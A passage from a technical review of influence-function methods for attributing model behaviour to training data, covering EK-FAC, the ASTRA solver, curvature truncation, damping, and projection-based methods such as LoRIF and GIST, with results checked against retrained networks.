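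If the total training loss is quadratic with Hessian $nH$, the wandering parameters have covariance $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. To first order, a displacement $\Delta$ changes the two losses by $q\cdot\Delta$ and $g\cdot\Delta$, so their covariance is

$$q^\top(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}g=\frac1n\,q^\top\left(H+\frac\gamma n I\right)^{-1}g .$$

The penalty acts as damping of $\gamma/n$ on the Hessian of the average loss. Flat directions get a large weight because the parameters vary most along them. The covariance also includes higher-order terms that the classical formula leaves out. The parameters need many steps to reach their full spread in a flat direction, so a short run should underweight the flattest directions, much as stopping an iterative inversion early does.

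Kreer and colleagues tested the sampling method by retraining an image classifier with about two million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's LDS was about the same as that of EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the damped inverse Gauss–Newton matrix, and both did better than the plain inner product of the gradients. On a small language model, the sampling method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling for that model. These results suggest that accounting for curvature helps, but none of the methods compared keeps only the top Hessian eigenvectors, so the results don't isolate the effect of dropping the bulk.

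## Removing low-curvature directions and checking against retraining

In the calculations so far, removing low-curvature directions could discard almost all of the influence or almost none, depending on the damping and on how quickly gradients shrink relative to curvature. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks by removing these directions from influence estimates and comparing the resulting predictions with retrained networks. They found that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell.

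Their experiment needed two tools: an approximate list of a network's eigenvectors, and an accurate way to apply the inverse curvature matrix.

### Curvature one layer at a time

The eigenvectors come from eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which ignores the curvature that couples different layers and approximates each layer's Gauss–Newton matrix separately. Even a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs has 131,328 parameters, including biases, so its matrix has about 17 billion entries.

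A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the loss's gradient at the output it feeds. The simpler method, K-FAC, treats these two factors as statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's matrix with two small ones, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output gradients, which together have fewer than 330,000 entries. Each pairing of an eigenvector of $A$ with an eigenvector of $S$ gives an approximate eigenvector for the whole layer, and K-FAC takes the product of their eigenvalues as the curvature in that direction.

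This product is wrong when the two factors are correlated. Suppose a weight's squared input is 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and the same is true of its squared output gradient. K-FAC multiplies the averages and gets a curvature of $1\times1=1$. The true value is 2 if both factors are non-zero on the same examples, and 0 if they are non-zero on opposite halves. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but corrects the curvature along each one, replacing it with the measured average of the squared gradient component in that direction. Any errors in the eigenvectors remain.

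### The ASTRA iteration

More computation does not make EK-FAC more accurate. An iterative solver can get as close to the exact answer as its user is willing to pay for. With $q$ as the query gradient, $G$ as the Gauss–Newton matrix and $\delta$ as the damping, the standard method solves $(G+\delta I)x=q$ by repeating

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\left[q-(G+\delta I)x_k\right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the two sides of the equation at the current $x_k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In practice, each step estimates $G$ from a random mini-batch. Koh and Liang used a version of this iteration, which can take thousands of steps.

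Wang and colleagues proposed a faster method, ASTRA, that multiplies each correction by the inverse from EK-FAC:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,(P+\delta I)^{-1}\left[q-(G+\delta I)x_k\right].$$

Here $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it using $G$ itself.

The two-parameter valley shows why this helps. Without damping and with $\alpha=0.1$, the plain iteration takes about 690 steps to halve the error in the flat direction, as slow as gradient descent. If $P$ has the correct curvatures, each ASTRA step removes 10 per cent of the remaining error in both directions, so halving it takes seven steps. Even if $P$ overestimates the flat curvature fivefold, halving the error in that direction takes only about 34 steps.

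In the paper's experiments, ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. The plain iteration was slow and very sensitive to its step size, and the best step size ranged from 0.01 for a convolutional network to 1 for a digit classifier.

### Damping from stopping early

A user who stops the plain iteration early gets an answer with too little weight on the flat directions. To see how much too little, follow the component along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda$, starting from zero. Each step multiplies the current value by $1-\alpha(\lambda+\delta)$ and adds $\alpha$ times the query's component. After $J$ steps, the query's component has the weight

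$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\left(1-\alpha(\lambda+\delta)\right)^j=\frac{1-\left(1-\alpha(\lambda+\delta)\right)^J}{\lambda+\delta}\approx\frac{1-e^{-\alpha J(\lambda+\delta)}}{\lambda+\delta}.$$

In a steep direction the exponential is negligible, and the weight is the correct $1/(\lambda+\delta)$. In a direction so flat that $\alpha J(\lambda+\delta)$ is far below 1, the exponential is about $1-\alpha J(\lambda+\delta)$, and the weight is only $\alpha J$. The expression

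$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\delta+1/(\alpha J)}$$

has the same two limits, which is why stopping after $J$ steps acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$.

For example, Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 and damping of 0.0001 for the plain iteration in their MNIST ablation. If the solver stops after 1,000 steps with these settings, the extra damping is 0.01, a hundred times the intended amount.

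| Curvature | Intended weight | Weight after 1,000 steps | Weight with extra damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 99 | 98 |
| 0.00001 | 9,091 | 99 | 99 |

Reducing the extra damping to 0.0001 would take 100,000 steps. So even when the user chooses very light damping, an influence method can treat the flat directions almost as if they all had the same curvature.

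Some damping is realistic because retraining also stops after a limited time. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore set the damping to $1/(\eta K)$ to represent $K$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$. For MNIST they used 0.0052. This matches $1/(0.3\times640)$, where 640 is a third of the training steps and 0.3 is the learning rate after allowing for momentum.

### Scores against retrained networks

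In most of the LDS tests, a single retrained network per subset would have been too noisy a target. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues averaged the outputs of 50 networks trained on each of the 100 half-size subsets of 6,144 digit images, which took 5,000 networks in all. For two small regression datasets, they trained 10,000 networks each. In image classification, the output to predict was the correct-class margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Unlike the loss, the margin keeps a sizeable gradient when the model is almost certain of the right answer.

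ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, although both used the same damping. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different random seeds often raised ASTRA's LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6.

The improvement was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. An ensemble of ASTRA estimates reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. In convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position. These assumptions can cause errors in steep directions as well as flat ones, so the result supports accurate inversion in general but is weak evidence about which directions matter.

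On FashionMNIST, the benefit of accurate inversion was much clearer when the scores came from an ensemble. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between training runs were the main limit on the accuracy of scores from a single model. Little or no gain in a single-model test is therefore weak evidence that the extra directions don't matter.

### Removing the flat directions

To find out which directions mattered, Wang and colleagues sorted the EK-FAC eigenvectors of fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST into five nested subspaces. The first contained every direction with curvature above $10^{-1}$, the second everything above $10^{-2}$, and so on down to $10^{-5}$. They lowered the damping to $10^{-4}$ so that the flat directions would keep a large weight. The ablation then had three steps.

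1. Run ASTRA or the plain iteration for a query, without restricting it to any subspace.
2. Project the current solution $x_k$ onto each of the five subspaces, which sets all its other components to zero.
3. Multiply each projected solution by the training examples' gradients to get influence scores, and compute their LDS.

They repeated steps 2 and 3 as the solver progressed and tracked the quadratic function $\tfrac12x^\top(G+\delta I)x-q^\top x$ within each subspace. The exact solution minimises this function, so if its value levels off in a subspace, this suggests that the solver has nearly converged there.

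Projecting onto the high-curvature subspaces lowered LDS, and LDS differed greatly between curvature thresholds. Each projection used the same solution, so these differences came from the discarded components and not from a worse solution in the steep directions.

With the plain iteration, the curves for the steep subspaces levelled off early, while the solver was still making progress in flatter directions. LDS kept rising after that, and the gap between the steep subspaces and the larger ones widened. The flat directions therefore helped predict how the retrained networks behaved, which cannot be shown by calculating their share of the influence score. With ASTRA, the flat directions lagged behind the steep ones much less.

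The ablation only approximates truncation to the dominant subspace. Each EK-FAC eigenvector lies within a single layer, but a true eigenvector can mix parameters from several, so discarding a low-curvature EK-FAC direction may also discard part of a true steep direction. The subspaces are also defined by curvature thresholds rather than a fixed number of dimensions, so the results do not give the LDS for the top ten eigenvectors. Flatter bands usually contain far more directions, and the gain from adding a band is the combined effect of all the directions in it.

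The experiments were also small. Both networks had four layers and fewer than 600,000 parameters, and the solver curves show results for one arbitrarily chosen query, averaged over ten random seeds.

### How the choice of damping affects the ablation

The damping in the ablation was about fifty times lower than in the main experiments. To see how much this could matter, suppose the five bands contain 10, 50, 250, 1,250 and 6,250 directions, with curvatures of 0.3, 0.03, 0.003, 0.0003 and 0.00003. If gradient variance equals curvature, as in the example spectrum, the scores from each subspace correlate with the full damped scores as follows.

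| Curvatures kept | Share of squared gradient | Correlation, damping 0.0001 | Correlation, damping 0.0052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above $10^{-1}$ | 52% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| above $10^{-2}$ | 77% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| above $10^{-3}$ | 90% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| above $10^{-4}$ | 97% | 0.87 | above 0.99 |
| above $10^{-5}$ | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In this example, directions with curvature below $10^{-3}$ contain only 10 per cent of the squared gradient, but they dominate the scores with the lower damping and hardly affect them with the higher damping. The gaps in the ablation may therefore differ in size for an estimate with ordinary damping.

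But the choice of damping can't explain the low LDS of the steepest subspace. Every direction in that subspace has a curvature above 0.1, so raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.0052 would change each direction's weight by at most about 5 per cent and barely alter the ranking of the subsets. With ordinary damping, the full estimate would change much more than the truncated one.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that an approximation can drop directions with curvature far below the damping and barely change the damped score. This does not conflict with the ablation, because LDS measures agreement with retraining rather than with the damped score. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction and cite the ablation as evidence that the flat directions may still matter for retraining.

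Their experiments used three classifiers, two trained on digits and one on a two-class version of CIFAR, each with 5,000 training examples. Heavy damping made the damped score easy to approximate, but LDS was typically highest with intermediate damping. Very light damping, which gives flat directions the most weight, is therefore not a reliable way to improve an estimate.

### Which errors in the curvature matter

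The networks in the ablation were too large for an exact eigendecomposition. Hong and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian, and compared five versions of the curvature matrix, each of which simplifies the one before:

- the Hessian;
- the Gauss–Newton matrix;
- the Gauss–Newton matrix with the coupling between layers removed;
- EK-FAC;
- K-FAC.

The networks classified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits and were trained on 1,617 of them. Hong and colleagues varied the networks' depth and width and the length of training, and retrained 5,000 networks in each setting to compute LDS. More accurate matrices generally gave higher scores. The Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or slightly better, followed by the remaining three in the order listed. Every method scored lower on deeper networks, and the scores differed less between methods towards the end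 of long training.

The table shows how much each of the four simplifications contributes to the total deterioration from the Hessian to K-FAC, for networks with eight layers of 16 units. "Error" is its share of the increase in approximation error, and "LDS" is its share of the drop in LDS.

| Simplification | Error, 10 passes | LDS, 10 passes | Error, 100 passes | LDS, 100 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | LDS, 1,000 passes |
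|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Removing coupling between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The negative entry means that LDS improved slightly at that step. "Passes" are passes through the training data.

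EK-FAC and K-FAC have the same eigenvectors, so the last row isolates the effect of wrong curvatures, which matter because an influence score divides by them. Across all the settings, they caused 35 to 70 per cent of the approximation error but only 18 to 46 per cent of the loss in LDS. They therefore never caused most of the loss in influence quality, although the paper's abstract attributes most of both the error and that loss to them.

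The mismatch between the two measures is greatest early in training. After ten passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix added only 3.5 per cent of the error but caused almost 72 per cent of the LDS loss. The definition of the error may help to explain this. For an approximate matrix $\hat H$ and a training gradient $g$, it is the average of

$$\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

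If $\hat H$ has the correct eigenvectors but gives direction $i$ a curvature of $\hat\lambda_i$, that direction contributes $(\lambda_i/\hat\lambda_i-1)^2$ times its share of the squared gradient to the measured error. Flat directions hold little of the gradient, so errors in them add little to the total. Truncation loses the part of the gradient outside the dominant subspace, so its error on this measure equals 1 minus the alignment. In the example spectrum that error is only 0.09, although truncation discards 99 per cent of the undamped self-influence, so a small error on this measure does not rule out a large error in influence.

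Hong and colleagues did not test truncation to the dominant subspace. They used no damping but dropped every eigenvalue with an absolute value below $10^{-4}$, even in the version with the full Hessian, and did not vary this threshold. Their results support keeping the curvatures accurate over a wide range, but do not show how far down that range should extend.

### Finding wrong labels and predicting retraining

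Truncation looked much better in the mislabelled-image test of Schioppa and colleagues, where keeping only the ten steepest directions gave an average precision of 84 per cent. Wrong-label detection and LDS depend on different information, so the same truncated estimate can do well on one and badly on the other.

In the earlier example, where a wrong label triples every gradient component, undamped self-influence using just the ten steep directions gives an AUC of about 0.999. But the truncated scores would have an LDS of only about 0.10, even if the full scores predicted retraining perfectly.

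A few directions are enough to detect a wrong label here because it makes the gradient larger in every direction. LDS instead depends on the effects that training examples have on *other* examples. These effects can be positive or negative, and the ten steep directions contain only 1 per cent of their variance.

The two tests also use the scores differently. A search for wrong labels uses only the order of the scores, and mainly needs mislabeled examples to come before correctly labeled ones. LDS on MNIST adds up the scores of 3,072 examples in each subset. Wang and colleagues note that a single score of the wrong size can spoil the total, so the scores need sensible relative sizes across the whole training set. A test that removes only the highest-ranked examples and retrains the model depends less on these relative sizes.

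Searching for related examples can favour truncation even more. Suppose that a tenth of the training data belongs to the query's class, and that each of these examples has a shared influence of 3, while the others have none. Every example also has an individual effect with a standard deviation of 2. A truncated score that kept only the shared part would rank every example of the query's class at the top. It would therefore beat the full score at finding examples of the same class, because individual effects would sometimes move an example of another class to the top of the full score's list. But the shared part has a variance of only $0.1\times0.9\times3^2=0.81$, compared with 4 for the individual part, so the truncated score's correlation with the full influence is only $\sqrt{0.81/4.81}=0.41$.

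These calculations show that the two kinds of result are compatible, but the studies' results may differ for other reasons. Schioppa et al. and Wang et al. used different networks, different approximations of the eigenvectors and different rules for choosing which directions to keep. Running both tests on the same truncated estimate would give a cleaner comparison.

A more controlled retrieval test uses retraining to establish which data the method should find. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a corpus with and without the sentences that contain a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus preferred the correct test sentence, they concluded that the removed sentences had taught the property. They then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences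 highly.

The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property itself. Those sentences may still have taught the model something that helped with the query, so it is unclear whether their high scores were mistakes. Retraining confirmed the effect of the removed sentences as a group, but it did not measure the effect of each sentence, so the individual scores could not be checked against it.

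Unlike Hong and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from correcting K-FAC's curvatures, and used the simpler K-FAC for their main experiments. They also compressed the gradients and rescaled them to unit length before comparing them, so the different result could come from the models, the processing of the gradients or the test.

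## Reduced-dimension influence estimates for language models

Influence estimates for large language models have to leave out some information. One gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing a gradient for each of 2.2 million training examples would take about 62 petabytes.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) computed influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC, which estimates a separate curvature for every direction within a layer. The analysis covered only the MLP layers, the feed-forward parts of a Transformer, so the attention parameters contributed nothing to the influence estimates.

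Later methods work in far fewer dimensions and choose them in different ways. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares EK-FAC against truncation to the steepest directions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) chooses directions by the variance of the training gradients, while *GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance of gradients from the target task. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) selects whole weight matrices.

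| Method | What it keeps | Weight inside | Weight outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | steepest directions | $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ | 0 |
| LoRIF | directions with the most gradient variance, after a random projection | $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ | $1/\delta$ |
| Random projection alone | random combinations of all directions | inverse of the projected matrix | no fixed weight |
| Component selection | weight matrices that best identify a known source | equal | 0 |
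| GIST | directions with the most variance among the target task's gradients | equal | 0 |

### Twenty steep directions

Bao and colleagues trained a small Transformer on newspaper text and analysed about 1.6 million of its parameters. For each of ten queries, they scored 500 training passages with several methods. They compared these scores with those from conjugate gradient, an iterative solver for the damped inverse, so the test measures agreement with another influence estimate, not with the results of retraining.

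For truncation, they used the method of Schioppa and colleagues, which finds the top eigenvectors by Arnoldi iteration, a close relative of the Lanczos method. They kept 20 eigenvectors and set the damping to 0.0001 for every method that inverts the curvature.

| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
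| Plain iteration | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Top 20 directions | 0.07 | 3.4 hours | 235 seconds |

Truncation did worse than the dot product, which ignores curvature. Bao and colleagues say that truncation takes about 120 times as long per query as EK-FAC, but the times they list differ by a factor of 66. Projecting a gradient onto 20 vectors takes only 20 inner products, so their implementation probably accounts for most of this time.

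The comparison is also limited to one number of directions and one level of damping. TRAK, the random-projection method of Park and colleagues, scored only 0.013, although it was designed to predict retraining. A low score here is therefore weak evidence that a method predicts retrained models poorly.

### How concentrated language-model gradients are

Twenty directions may also contain much less of the gradient in a language model than in a small classifier. Gur-Ari and colleagues found 93 per cent of a digit network's mean gradient in ten directions. Song and colleagues found over 90 per cent in two directions for a small Transformer, but that model had only two output labels.

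Li and colleagues measured something closer to what influence functions use. They computed randomly projected gradients for the 232,585 training passages of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each layer, these gradients form the rows of a matrix $G$. The share of their total squared length that lies in the span of the top $r$ eigenvectors of $G^\top G$ is the gradients' average alignment with that span, where longer gradients count more. Li and colleagues describe the concentration as only moderate.

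Min and colleagues made a similar calculation for Llama2-7B, using the gradients of 285 exam questions. The top 150 directions contained 95 per cent of the gradients' squared length. In a later test on the same benchmark, the top ten contained about 40 per cent. But 285 gradients can span at most 285 directions, and the top directions were fitted to these same gradients, so gradients from new questions would probably align with them less well.

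The mean gradient seems to be spread out too. The exponents that Meterez and colleagues fitted for a language model imply that each tenfold range of ranks contains 69 to 88 per cent as much of the squared gradient as the range before it.

These figures give little reason to expect that ten or twenty directions would be enough for a language model, though none of them measures the share of a per-example gradient that lies in the span of the full Hessian's top eigenvectors.

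### Giving the remaining directions one weight

LoRIF keeps the top $r$ eigenvectors of $G^\top G$ in each layer but doesn't discard the rest. If $V_r$ contains these eigenvectors and $\Sigma_r^2$ their eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$, the Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a low-rank matrix plus a simple one, gives

$$\left(V_r\Sigma_r^2V_r^\top+\delta I\right)^{-1}=\frac1\delta I-\frac1{\delta^2}V_r\left(\Sigma_r^{-2}+\frac1\delta I\right)^{-1}V_r^\top .$$

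The right-hand side equals $1/(\sigma_i^2+\delta)$ along a kept eigenvector and $1/\delta$ along every other direction. LoRIF therefore uses the "flattening" described earlier, and with $r=0$ it reduces to the dot product of the gradients.

Li and colleagues approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix with $G^\top G$, which uses the real labels, so the objections of Kunstner and colleagues apply. But using $G^\top G$ also makes the gradient variance along each of its eigenvectors exactly proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue, which was only an idealisation in the example spectrum.

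To see how much the weight given to the remaining directions can matter, suppose 10,000 directions have curvatures of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, with gradient variance equal to curvature. With damping of 0.001, the scores from the two treatments correlate with the full damped scores as follows.

| Directions kept | Share of squared gradient | Others get weight 0 | Others get weight $1/\delta$ |
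|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no score | 0.19 |
| 20 | 37% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 53% | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The dot product (top row) does slightly better than truncation to 20 directions, which matches the ranking Bao and colleagues found. Flattening is much more accurate than truncation here, especially when the omitted curvatures are no larger than the damping.

LoRIF's rule for damping helps meet this condition. The usual rule sets the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, but LoRIF averages over only about the top $r$ eigenvalues, which gives a larger value. With 1,000 directions kept in this made-up spectrum, LoRIF's rule gives damping of 0.00074, about 7.6 times the usual amount.

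### What the reductions cost in GPT2-small

LoRIF reduces the gradients in two other ways. First, a random projection shrinks both dimensions of each layer's gradient matrix. In a layer with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, for example, it can reduce the gradient from 2.4 million numbers to 147,456, in a 768-by-192 matrix. LoRIF then approximates this smaller matrix with one of low rank. A rank-1 approximation needs only $768+192=960$ numbers, but the part of the matrix it discards differs from example to example.

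Li and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 random halves of the training data, retraining GPT2-small five times on each half. They compared LoRIF with EK-FAC and with LoGRA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of projection but inverts the whole projected matrix.

| Method | Size of projected gradient | Rank stored | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | no projection | full | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
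| LoRIF | 1/16 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 1/64 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 16 | 0.306 | 256 GiB | 166 seconds |
| LoGRA | 1/256 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Dot product | 1/64 | full | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

The dot product and the more accurate version of LoGRA use projections of the same size, so the increase in LDS from 0.058 to 0.312 comes from accounting for curvature. A fraction of the eigenvectors is enough to get most of this gain, since LoRIF's LDS approached that of the full inverse with $r$ well below the number of projected dimensions.

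Even so, the two best LoRIF estimates in the table kept 16,384 directions per layer, far more than the 20 that Bao and colleagues kept in their whole model. Li and colleagues also didn't test a version that gives the remaining directions no weight, so we can't tell from their results how much of LoRIF's accuracy depends on keeping them.

Reducing the projected gradient from 1/64 to 1/256 of its original size lowered LoGRA's LDS by almost a third. Storing fewer ranks also lowered LDS, but LoRIF could make up for this by using a larger projection in the same amount of storage.

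Retraining larger models would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues retrieved the highest-scoring examples, took one training step on them and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On Olmo3-7B, with equally large projections, LoRIF scored slightly lower than LoGRA (0.495 against 0.546 per cent) but used a twentieth of the storage. With a larger projection, LoRIF scored 0.986 per cent and still used less than half of LoGRA's storage. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF with a larger projection scored 0.391 per cent, against 0.177 for LoGRA.

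This test is a poor way to check whether an influence estimate gives flat directions the right weight. A single step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, whatever the curvature, so for a small enough step the exact dot product of the gradients would be the best predictor. But the projected dot product scored only 0.411 on Olmo3-7B, perhaps because of projection error or the optimiser. On GPT2-small, however, the test agreed closely with LDS for all the gradient-based methods Li and colleagues compared.

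### When random projection preserves influence

A random projection mixes directions instead of selecting some of them. In the two-parameter valley, a projection to one dimension might add the two gradient components, which makes the projected curvature $10+0.01=10.01$. An example with gradient $(0,1)$ has a true self-influence of 100, but its projected self-influence is about 0.1, because the projected curvature comes almost entirely from the steep direction. With damping of 100, the true and projected values are 0.0100 and 0.0091, so the mixing causes little error.

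Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without damping, a projection preserves every score between gradients in the span of the curved directions only if it keeps all these directions distinct. It therefore needs at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. With damping, the required number depends instead on the *effective dimension*

$$d_\delta=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta},$$

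in which a direction counts fully if its curvature is far above $\delta$ and hardly at all if it is far below. (Fisher and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity.) For the made-up spectrum of 10,000 directions, $d_\delta$ is about 2,400 with damping of 0.001 and 69 with damping of 0.1.

A projection with relative error $\varepsilon$ needs a constant times $d_\delta/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, plus a small term for the probability of failure. In tests on small image classifiers, 10 to 100 times $d_\delta$ was enough to bring the LDS close to the method's best. At that rate, the spectrum with damping of 0.001 would need at least 24,000 projected dimensions, more than the original 10,000. Projection therefore reduces the dimension only when the damping is heavy or the spectrum decays fast.

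The guarantee also allows large errors, because $\varepsilon$ is relative to the *undamped* self-influences of the two examples. These average 10,000 in this spectrum, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows an error of 1,000. A typical score between two different examples, with damping of 0.001, is about 30. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that individual scores are accurate.

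LoGRA and LoRIF project each gradient matrix from both sides, which saves memory but weakens the guarantee. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, the number of dimensions required for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions instead of four times as many.

An unseen query text can cause another problem, because its gradient can have a component in a direction where no training example has any. This component contributes nothing to the true influence, but projection can mix it with directions that do. Suppose the valley has a third parameter that doesn't affect the training loss, and a projection adds all three gradient components. A training gradient of $(1,0,0)$ and a query gradient of $(0,0,1)$ then have a true influence of zero but a projected one of about 0.1. Hu and colleagues' bound on this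 leakage requires roughly as many dimensions as there are non-zero eigenvalues, even with damping, though in their experiments the leakage shrank quickly as the number of dimensions grew.

### Selecting whole weight matrices

Hinterleitner and colleagues asked whether selecting parts of a model's gradient works better than projecting all of it. They divided the gradient of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters into 113 components, one per weight matrix, and used 988 pairs of prompts and answers from the model's fine-tuning set.

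GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair, and the method used the cosine between gradients to try to identify the original among five similar candidates. In a harder version, the model itself answered the paraphrased prompt, and this new answer was used to find the original pair. A greedy search built a set of components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased pair | Model's own answer |
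|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Best selected components | 99.8% | about 36% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% |

The selection for paraphrased pairs used less than 5 per cent of the parameters. On these pairs, random projection to 1 per cent of the full size reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, including its mistakes. The search for the selection took about four hours, compared with over 900 for the random projections, mainly because the search could use stored dot products for each component.

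The 36 per cent is probably too high. Hinterleitner and colleagues do not describe any held-out queries, so they seem to have chosen components using the same examples on which they measured accuracy. The full gradient's 21.8 per cent is also hard to distinguish from guessing, since the standard error with 988 queries is about 1.3 percentage points.

A paraphrase's source is not necessarily the training example that most affected the model's answer. The scores don't use the Hessian, and the test doesn't involve retraining, so the results only show which components help to recognise related text. If a few components with large gradients dominate the cosine similarity between full gradients, leaving them out may help for much the same reason that dividing by curvature does, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

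Bao and colleagues made a comparison that includes curvature. When they left out the attention parameters, which were a quarter of those they analysed, EK-FAC's correlation with the reference fell from 0.61 to 0.52. They consider this drop acceptable for large models.

### Choosing directions from the target task

GIST selects fine-tuning data for a target task. The models in its experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small low-rank correction to each. GIST computes gradients for a few examples of the task, finds the top $r$ directions among them, and projects each candidate training example's gradient onto these directions. A candidate's score is its highest cosine similarity with any of the task examples.

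Min and colleagues argue that methods which rescale each parameter separately are unsuitable for LoRA, because its parameters interact. With two parameters, for example, the Hessian

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01 along the two diagonals of the plane. A method that uses only the matrix's diagonal entries sees a curvature of 1 for both parameters and misses the flat direction entirely.

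GIST can represent such diagonal directions, but it weights all the directions it keeps equally. This is harmless for a dot product, because if the subspace they span contains the query's gradient, projecting the training gradient onto that subspace leaves their dot product unchanged.

The same isn't true of influence, because the inverse Hessian usually turns the query's gradient out of the subspace. In the valley, let the query's gradient be $(1,1)$ and the training gradient $(1,-1)$. These are orthogonal, so projecting the training gradient onto the query's direction gives a score of 0. But the full influence score is $0.1-100=-99.9$, so the example is strongly harmful.

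Min and colleagues tested GIST by fine-tuning on the top-ranked 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples and measuring accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy gain over the original model across three benchmarks, in percentage points. LESS is an earlier method that combines random projection with Adam's rescaling of each parameter.

| Model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | GIST 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
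| Llama2-7B | +2.6 | +5.9 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.2 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

GIST achieved this with between 9 and 150 directions, compared with 8,192 projected dimensions for LESS. A very small subspace can therefore be enough to select useful training data. But this result tests only data selection, and a method can choose a good set of examples without estimating each one's influence accurately.

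The evidence for removing low-variance directions is also weak. On the exam questions, accuracy was 62.1 per cent with 10 directions, 62.9 with 150 and 62.5 with all 285. The value for 150 matches the main result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs, so these differences could be noise. On TydiQA, a set of reading questions in nine languages, GIST used nine directions for nine examples, so it removed no directions.

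More concentrated gradients didn't lead to better selection either. The task's gradients concentrated further in their leading directions as fine-tuning continued, but for Llama3.2-3B on TydiQA, accuracy fell from 69.2 per cent when selection used gradients from the first pass through the data to 64.3 per cent when it used gradients from the fourth. Min and colleagues suggest that the later gradients had lost useful directions, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

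### Pre-training data after fine-tuning

Bao and colleagues' main aim was to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pre-training data. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\tfrac\alpha2\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, which keeps the parameters close to their pre-trained values $\theta_{\text{pt}}$. Removing a pre-training example shifts those values by some $\Delta_{\text{pt}}$. For the fine-tuned parameters to remain at a minimum, they must shift by

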